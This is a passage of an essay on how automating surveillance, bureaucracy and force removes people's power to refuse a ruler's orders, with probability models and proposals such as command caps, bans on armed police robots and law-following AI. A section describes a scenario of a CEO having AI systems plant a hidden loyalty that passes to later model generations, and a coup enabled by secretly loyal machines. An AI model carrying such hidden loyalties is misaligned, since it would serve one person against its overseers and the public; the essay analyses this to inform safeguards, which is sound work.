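### Stopping protests before they start

A ruler who can stop protests early may seldom have to order anyone to use force. Minxin Pei, who studies Chinese surveillance, explained in an interview with Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, that killing protesters, as the Chinese government did in 1989, damages the government's reputation and reveals its weakness. Preventive repression deals with the organisers before a protest starts.

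Suppose ten people are planning a march that 10,000 others would join. Twenty officers could visit all ten organisers the evening before. An officer who would refuse to fire on a crowd may see little wrong with visiting an organiser at home. If machines can reliably find the organisers, the ruler may never need police who are willing to fire on the crowd.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether face recognition reduces unrest in China. They used a database of news reports to find 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also found 28,023 contracts between security agencies and face recognition companies among 2,997,105 government purchases made between 2013 and 2019.

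Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures typically vary), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because the places that buy the most tend to have the most unrest, and a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of protest.

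Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which police cannot control. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder help to predict whether unrest will occur in a prefecture. The study used 18 weather measures to estimate how much unrest each prefecture's weather would normally bring. It then checked whether the same weather brought less unrest where police had already bought more face recognition.

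Police face recognition weakened the effect of weather on unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount of the technology, a rise of one standard deviation in the unrest predicted from the weather went with a rise of 0.92 standard deviations in actual unrest. Where police had one standard deviation more of the technology, the rise was 0.69, a quarter smaller. Buying high-resolution cameras as well cut the effect of the weather by about half, while cameras alone made no difference. Face recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect richer or more modern local governments.

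The purchases also changed police hiring. A year after buying the technology, departments were recruiting fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

This is good evidence that face recognition helps to prevent unrest, but the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Although no one controlled the weather, people did decide how much to buy, so prefectures that bought more may have differed in ways the study didn't measure. The result was only weakly significant in two of the four versions of the main test. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

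China still has many protests. Freedom House, a US group that monitors political freedom, recorded 5,343 acts of dissent there in 2025, 44 percent more than in 2024. Its *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted 846 protests from April to June. A Taiwanese news report by 吳 (2026), *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計*, gives a count of 948 from July to September, a third fewer than a year earlier. Freedom House thinks tighter censorship helps to explain the year-on-year fall, so the real number of protests may not have dropped.

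These figures are evidence against the idea that surveillance makes protest rare, but weaker evidence on whether it prevents the protests that rulers fear most. Workers led 44 percent of the events from July to September and homeowners led 27 percent, often over unpaid wages or property. A government can tolerate builders who demand their pay more easily than a movement that demands its removal from power.

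Pei's main objection is that the Chinese system monitors people the authorities already consider threats and can't predict new ones. The protests against covid lockdowns in late 2022 took the government by surprise. They began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and the authorities in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. Pei told Cheung that copycat protests spread if the police do not act within the first 24 hours.

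Watching people also takes more work as the number of suspects grows. In a 2024 interview with China Leadership Monitor (*CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei*), Pei estimates that two of China's mass surveillance programmes cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1 percent of the population. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities sometimes assign five people to watch one important target. Doing this for even one in ten of the people in these programmes would take about 5 million watchers, while China has about 2 million uniformed police. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if another 1 percent of the population began protesting.

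### Officials who can stall

A ruler also needs salaries paid, permits issued and election results certified, along with thousands of other tasks that involve neither surveillance nor force. Officials can delay any of these by losing a file or asking for legal advice. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and installed the nationalist Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Most of the German army did nothing to stop them, but Kapp gave up after four days in which ministry officials would not work for him, the central bank refused him money and workers went on strike.

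Davidson describes a similar case in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. After a coup in Ghana, dissatisfaction with military rule became so widespread that the country returned to a more democratic government. Davidson thinks powerful AI could have changed the outcome by replacing the people who would not cooperate.

Rulers have reasons to want such replacements even if they aren't planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper about how people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over their work, gives control as one reason. AI systems, if a government can control them, do not take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge orders because of personal convictions. The Forethought report raises particular concern about institutions such as electoral commissions, whose job includes restraining the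 ruler.

Automating office work would also let governments use powers they now lack the staff to use. Tokson points out that with enough cameras, American police could find grounds to arrest almost anyone for a minor offence such as jaywalking. A government could then choose its targets for political reasons and justify each arrest with a real offence. Previously, finding those offences would have taken many officials, some of whom might have questioned why the suspects were all from the opposition.

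However, officials may be the easiest people in the enforcement chain to replace. Most of their work consists of reading, writing and moving information between databases, which language models already do well. Robodebt's software kept issuing debts despite a compliance officer's warnings. Stalling by officials also takes effect slowly, so it threatens a ruler who needs a working government but does little to protect a crowd from soldiers who will arrive that night.

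### A chain of three links

A simple model can compare these answers. Suppose a ruler wants to arrest the leaders of a protest. This requires officers to identify them, a judge to approve the arrests and police to seize the leaders. Assume the chance that people carry out the order is 0.9 for identification, 0.8 for the decision and 0.5 for force.

If each group decides independently, the order has a 36 percent chance of succeeding (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). Automating a link raises its probability to 1, assuming the machine always works.

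| What the ruler automates | Chance that the order succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% |
| Identification | 40% |
| The decision | 45% |
| Identification and the decision | 50% |
| Force | 72% |
| All three | 100% |

Automating force alone helps the ruler more than automating both surveillance and legal decisions, because the police are the most likely to refuse. Automating a link divides the ruler's chance of success by the probability that the people at that link would have cooperated, so the gain is largest where cooperation is least likely.

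A link's place in the chain does not affect how much a ruler gains by automating it. If the police would use force 90 percent of the time but the officers asked to identify the leaders would agree only 50 percent of the time, automating identification alone would raise the chance that the whole order is carried out to 72 percent. People do sometimes refuse at this link, as a South Korean intelligence official did in 2024 when asked to help trace politicians. The most useful link to automate might therefore be surveillance in one country and force in another.

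Machines also fail, and a robot arrest team that worked only 40 percent of the time would reduce the chance of success from 36 to 29 percent. This ruler would do better to rely on the reluctant police. But if the police would obey only one time in ten, using the same robots would make success four times as likely as relying on the police would. The rulers with the least reliable enforcers therefore have the most to gain from buying machines early.

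### When refusals are connected

In reality, the three groups do not decide independently. Judges and police officers follow the same news and try to guess whether the government will survive. As an extreme case, suppose that the judge refuses only when the police would also refuse, and the officers who identify people refuse only when the judge would. Without any automation, the order then succeeds whenever the police obey, which is half the time. Automating identification and the decision would not raise that chance. Automating force would raise it to 80 percent, because success would then depend only on whether the judge obeys.

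Machines at one link can also change what people do at another. Suppose the ruler uses automated surveillance to find and remove disloyal police officers, which raises the probability of success at the force link from 0.5 to 0.7. Automating identification and the decision would then give a 70 percent chance of success, almost as high as automating force would give.

Surveillance helps even more if it makes confrontations unnecessary. Suppose that identification and the decision are automatic and that early warnings let the ruler prevent a share *d* of protests without using force. The ruler gets his way in all of those cases and in half of the rest, or 0.5 + 0.5*d*. This is better than automating force alone if *d* is above 0.44. In the Chinese study, police face recognition reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by a quarter to a half. That isn't a measure of *d*, but it suggests that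 surveillance could sometimes help a ruler more than robots would.

In a coup, soldiers' expectations can matter as much as force. On AXRP, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a study of coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to be on the winning side. Coup leaders therefore capture radio stations and announce that the army supports them. Each unit that hears no objection becomes more likely to believe the announcement, even if most soldiers privately oppose the coup.

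For this reason, Davidson thinks a coup could succeed even if only 10 percent of the machines in an automated army were secretly loyal to the plotter, as long as the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In an army that was still mostly human, a few hundred obedient drones over the capital might similarly convince hesitant officers that the ruler would win, making them more likely to obey. But if the drones failed in public, the same officers might conclude that the government would fall.

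### Fewer people without full automation

Like better weapons, machines can reduce the number of people a ruler needs without completely taking over any link. Suppose only 500 of 10,000 police officers are willing to break up a protest. The attempt fails if it takes 1,000 officers, but succeeds if machines cut that number to 100.

Under the refusal test, the link still depends on people, since nothing would happen if all 10,000 officers refused. But the machines have cut the number of officers needed from 1,000 to 100, so stopping the task now takes 9,901 refusals instead of 9,001. A cut to 500 would have been enough for the ruler.

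Tokson calls the political effect of automating police work authoritarian drift. As more of the work is automated, a commander needs fewer officers to control an area, and in the extreme case one person could do it alone. This could happen in a town as well as a country. An American sheriff with automated patrols, for example, would need to persuade fewer deputies to ignore the law.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, security forces constrain a government in two ways. If the government badly harms the population its soldiers and police come from, they may mutiny or stand aside while others overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole units or as individuals. Partial automation weakens both constraints, because a smaller force contains fewer people with relatives among those it is used against, and the government can choose its members more carefully.

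The effect may extend to voting rights. Von Knebel thinks the need for soldiers better explains the rise of democracy than fear of armed citizens, which he doubts was the cause because countries with many guns are not much more democratic than others. European governments passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when they were asking many citizens to fight. A government that fights with drones has less reason to offer the vote in exchange for military service, though it may still need its citizens' taxes.

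The ruler in the example also has to work out which 500 officers are loyal. A loyalty check that is right 90 percent of the time would pass 450 of the loyal officers and 950 of the others. In a squad of 100 chosen from those who passed, only about 32 would obey every order, and the rest might refuse when the ruler most needed them.

A smaller workforce can also give each member more power. If the ruler kept only 100 trained operators and needed all of them for a task, any one of them could stop it by refusing. If the ruler instead trained all 500 loyal officers, 401 would have to refuse to stop it. Automation therefore protects a ruler best when the ruler has many more loyal people than posts to fill, which means paying people who are usually idle.

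Remote control would make the remaining people easier to supervise. A commenter on Roff's post pointed out that the operators of riot-control robots could all work in a few buildings, where a few armed loyalists could watch many unarmed operators. Digital records would also show which operators had hesitated, whereas an officer in a crowded square can deliberately let a protester escape and say he lost his grip.

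### Who builds, repairs and commands the machines

A ruler who replaces police officers with machines becomes more dependent on the engineers, suppliers and mechanics who keep the machines working. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud and AI services, after The Guardian had reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. One supplier's refusal can therefore withdraw the work of thousands of people at once. But the unit had reportedly already moved the recordings elsewhere, so a customer refused by one company may just switch to another.

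The state also depends on people to maintain its equipment. Pei told Cheung that people wrongly expect technology to save governments money. Face recognition cameras need constant cleaning, and China is a dusty country. Data networks break down and need updates. Local governments pay about 85 percent of China's domestic security costs and are short of money. Some cameras may stop working because nobody has paid for cleaning, even if the cleaners support the government.

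Technicians have less opportunity than police officers to refuse a particular order, because they work without knowing how the equipment will be used. Someone who cleans a camera doesn't know whose face it will identify, and a mechanic who repairs a drone in March can't tell whether the police will use it in June to find a lost child or to gas a crowd. They would have to object to the whole system instead.

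A technicians' strike also takes time to have an effect. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 robots, needs 500 to hold the capital, and loses 2 percent of the working ones each day without repairs. The number still working falls below 500 on day 35. Bangladesh's prime minister fled the day after her army refused to enforce a curfew, so a strike that took five weeks to work would be too slow to decide a crisis like that one. It could still bring down a ruler who faced months of unrest. A supplier who could switch the robots off remotely would have far more power than the technicians.

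The greatest power may belong to whoever can change the machines' instructions. Someone who wants to turn a human army against its commander has to win over many officers, any of whom might report the plot. With an automated army, access to the software might be enough. The Forethought report describes how a company's chief executive could replace his engineers with AI systems that obey only him, then order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. That generation would pass it on to later ones until an army bought them. In 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because of the technical work required. They expected it to become easier once AI did that work.

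A ruler who bought such machines would replace the risk of a mutiny with the risk of a takeover by the company that made them. Buying from several competing companies would reduce that risk, but the ruler would then depend on more people. If the government developed the machines itself, its own officials and engineers would have the same power.

Davidson and his co-authors think even these people could eventually become replaceable, because AI systems would design the machines and robots would manufacture them. Software engineers may be among the first to lose their power to refuse, since AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Mechanics will probably keep theirs longer. Replacing a damaged motor in a cramped space takes dexterous hands, and so does handcuffing someone. But a person may resist, so robots may learn to repair one another before they can arrest people.

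## Proposals to keep human refusal in the chain

Mechanics may keep their power to refuse for longer than police officers do, but only because of how the technology is developing. Several proposals would instead decide in advance who can stop an order. They would give that power to officials who check a machine's work, the people who command it, the machine itself or the company that sells it.

### Friction at another link

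Hartzog and colleagues propose a conservation principle. When automation makes surveillance, analysis or action more efficient, the agency should keep or add a proportionate amount of inefficiency and human judgement elsewhere. People should review the offences that cameras flag and the decisions that software makes, and they should hear appeals against automatic penalties. Inefficiency can also come from procedure, such as the permission police need before they tap a phone, or from the public, as when protesters wear masks to defeat face recognition.

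Hartzog and colleagues base the principle on the idea that legislators wrote most laws expecting the police to miss or forgive many offences. In the speed-limit experiment, software could issue more than 500 tickets for a single hour's drive. They also argue that perfect enforcement would prevent the kind of lawbreaking that changes bad laws, such as Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's.

One scenario comes from Modesto, California, where police officer Steve Silva decided whether to approve each red-light camera ticket. The camera company sent him about 40 cases each morning. He spent a few hours on them and rejected about 20 percent, or eight a day, often because the picture was unclear. If the work took three hours, he spent about four and a half minutes on each case. At that pace, the 500 tickets from one drive would take him more than 37 hours, so the city could issue them only by hiring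 more reviewers or checking less carefully. His review therefore limited the number of tickets as well as the errors in them. Iowa City went further with an ordinance that barred camera tickets unless an officer at the scene saw the offence and issued the ticket there.

Silva could catch a bad photograph, but he would have had trouble telling whether the policy behind it was bad. If a mayor put cameras only in districts that voted for the opposition, each of the 40 cases might still look sound. Someone who sees where all the cameras are is more likely to notice the abuse than someone who sees one car at a time.

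Adding friction at a later stage to offset automation at an earlier one becomes harder as automation spreads. An agency that automates detection can add friction to decisions, and one that automates decisions can add it to the use of force. Once force is automated too, the only stage left is an appeal, which comes too late for someone the police have shot. This is a reason to protect human control over force most strongly, even if detection and decisions become fully automatic.

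Hartzog and colleagues concede that preserving police discretion also preserves prejudice. They cite Joh, who notes that American police often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for other crimes. Replacing those stops with cameras, she argues, could change policing dramatically. A Black driver might reasonably prefer a camera that tickets everyone to an officer who chooses whom to stop.

### Tokson's rules for cameras and robots

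Tokson wants American courts to use the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, to prevent authoritarian rule as well as protect privacy. Courts would judge each system on the assumption that police will use it everywhere and aggressively. Police could search camera footage after someone reported a crime, but only for places and people clearly connected with it, and perhaps only for serious crimes. Courts or legislatures could also forbid AI systems from generating their own crime reports.

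That last rule would leave much of detection to victims and witnesses. This would do little harm in burglary cases, because householders have good reason to call the police. But few people would report their neighbours for holding a political meeting, so the rule would preserve the public's power to refuse where a ruler most wants to remove it. The drawback is that a camera could record an assault in an empty alley without alerting anyone. Police could also evade the rule by letting software tip off an officer who then files the report, and excluding the evidence in court would do little to restrain a government that never meant to hold a trial.

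Tokson would ban robots from ever using deadly force to defend themselves, and would normally have a human operator direct it manually when a robot has to protect a person's life. Manual control is harder to reduce to a formality than a rule that someone must approve each shot, because the robot uses no deadly force until the operator acts. But Green's criticism of human oversight would still apply if the operator simply aimed at whoever the software had marked. Tokson also suggests civilian boards that could decide which crimes AI systems may police and hear complaints about the systems.

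### Bills against armed police robots

At least eight US states had barred police from using armed drones by the end of 2017, according to The Verge Today. Many such laws apply only to drones, and San Francisco's ban on killing by robot still lets police use robots for nonlethal force. EFF therefore argues that a ban should cover both drones and robots, whether they are armed with guns, Tasers, rubber bullets or pepper spray. It also wants cities not to buy armed machines.

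Lawmakers disagree about whether bans on armed robots should cover the police. A 2021 bill would have barred New York City's police from using armed robots or threatening to use them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021). Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* contrasts a later state bill aimed at civilians with a Montana bill that would also apply to local police. The failed Massachusetts bill would also have required a warrant before a robot entered private property, except in an emergency, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts.

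The argument against a ban is that robots can protect both officers and suspects from harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill because it made no exception for police, Police Magazine reported. He argued that remotely operated robots can drive an armed suspect out of a building without killing anyone. In 2026 Senator Jim Justice's office announced a bill for a federal trial of police drones with non-lethal devices, for use in emergencies such as shootings and hostage-taking. A ban could list such cases as exceptions, but police would then own the machines and could use them for other purposes.

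EFF's rule against buying armed drones matters because a ruler with a compliant legislature can repeal a ban on using them in a day. If the police already have 1,000 of them, they can send them out that night, but if they have none, the ruler still has to buy them. A ban on purchases could therefore protect people for months after its repeal, which might be long enough to outlast a crisis.

Some limits are much easier to undo. Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long range drones* (2026) describes a proposed restriction on the Department of Homeland Security, whose Coast Guard was buying large unarmed drones. Limits in annual spending bills usually expire unless Congress renews them. The proposal also left the Pentagon free to buy armed drones.

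### The UN talks in Geneva

An international treaty would be harder for one ruler to repeal, but governments must first agree on it. In November 2026, Austria, Brazil and five other countries asked a UN conference in Geneva to start negotiating rules on weapons that kill without human control. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

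The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Stanciuc attributes the failure to Russia, while campaigners quoted by the Associated Press also blamed the United States. Most countries supported work on a treaty. They could negotiate one elsewhere without the objectors, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

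Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons might not protect protesters. The convention covers armed conflict, and its amended text excludes riots and similar disturbances. The chemical weapons treaty similarly forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it on crowds. A treaty on autonomous weapons could still help by reducing the number that armies could turn on their own citizens.

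Governments worry that rivals won't follow the same rules. This is a serious objection to limiting weapons on the battlefield, where Ukraine, for example, would lose soldiers if it gave up a weapon that Russia kept. It is a much weaker objection to banning the use of such weapons at home. France could forbid the use of robots to break up protests in Paris without becoming less safe, even if Russia used them in Moscow.

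### Limiting how much force one person commands

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests rules that would make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opponents. One would cap the autonomous force that any one person may command. Others would require several people to authorise an operation, or require software that stops the weapons from working in certain places.

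Suppose an army has 1,000 robots and each officer independently has a 50 percent chance of obeying an order to seize the capital. One officer commands all the robots unless there is a cap on how many each officer can command, and a cap of 50 would divide them among 20 officers. A stricter rule would require two officers to agree before each group of 50 could move.

| Who commands the robots | Chance that at least 500 move | Chance that at least 700 move |
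|---|---|---|
| One officer | 50% | 50% |
| 20 officers, with 50 robots each | 59% | 6% |
| 20 pairs of officers, with 50 robots per pair | 1.4% | Under 0.01% |

If the ruler needs only 500 robots, the cap alone makes the ruler slightly more likely to succeed, because half the officers can refuse without stopping the operation. The cap works much better when the ruler needs most of the robots. Requiring pairs of officers to agree works in both cases, as long as the ruler can't choose the officers. If the ruler chose officers who each had an 80 percent chance of obeying, the ruler would still get at least 500 robots more than 90 percent of the time, even with pairs. A cap therefore needs a rule about who appoints the commanders and a limit on how many spare robots the army owns.

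A Pentagon directive currently sets US military policy on autonomous weapons, and Forethought notes that the Pentagon could rescind it at any time. A limit written into law would be harder to remove, and one written into the robots' software would hold only if the ruler couldn't change the software.

### Machines that follow the law

Forethought also proposes that governments use AI trained to follow the law, and not just its operator's instructions. This would move some of the power to refuse from people to machines. In a simpler version, the AI would only have to refuse to help undermine the constitution.

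A law-following system should fairly easily recognise some orders as illegal, such as the one South Korea's special forces commander received in 2024 to drag lawmakers out of parliament before they could vote. An order to arrest opposition supporters for jaywalking would be harder to refuse, because each arrest might be lawful and the system would have to detect that the police were ignoring everyone else who jaywalked. The designers would also have to decide which laws the system follows and how sure it must be that an order is illegal before it refuses. Leading models interpret European laws differently, which suggests that two law-following systems could respond differently to the same order.

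A ruler can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's cabinet pass laws without its consent, so a system that followed the law in force would have followed the cabinet's laws. The simpler version might have done better, because it could have refused to arrest opposition deputies before the vote. But whoever trains the model decides what counts as undermining the constitution, so this protection depends on the ruler not controlling the training.

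Detailed logs could let other branches of government check what the machines did. Forethought suggests treating records of the government's AI use as official federal records and having software automatically report suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. AI systems can record their reasoning and actions in far more detail than officials do, which could partly make up for the loss of officials who might have leaked. But logs alone can't stop an order. A committee controlled by the ruler's party may ignore them, and in a coup the shooting could be over before anyone read them.

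### Anthropic and the Department of War

A supplier can refuse before the government gives an order. The US company Anthropic tested this in a dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, over the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept.

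Anthropic refused, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban. He said AI surveillance threatened fundamental liberties, while fully autonomous weapons did not yet have the safeguards to be used safely, according to The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails*. The second reason could stop applying as the technology improves. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported every other lawful national security use. These limits were narrow. Forethought writes that the military had reportedly already used Claude in its raid on Venezuela's president and to help choose targets in Iran.

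In March the department formally declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days. In August a judge in Northern California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government in a separate case. By two votes to one, it found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, Bot Mutiny reported.

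The government can argue on democratic grounds that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and that a company able to veto surveillance could later veto a country's defence. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Refusing to sell a product for two purposes also gives a company much less power than running an army would, because the government can buy from someone else.

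But that also makes the refusal weak. The department could look for a supplier without such limits, and the six months it allowed for removing Claude gave it time to do so. Forethought points out that a supplier may not know when a customer breaks its terms, because government contracts often forbid it to keep any data. It suggests that AI researchers at several companies could jointly pledge to boycott certain uses, which would make it harder to find a replacement. This threat will weaken as AI takes over more of the researchers' work.

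The dispute drew elected politicians into the question. In June 2026 Senator Schiff's office announced a bill on the same two subjects, which would require a clear chain of command for autonomous lethal strikes (*Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Such a law would bind the department whichever company it bought from, and a president would need the votes of Congress to repeal it.
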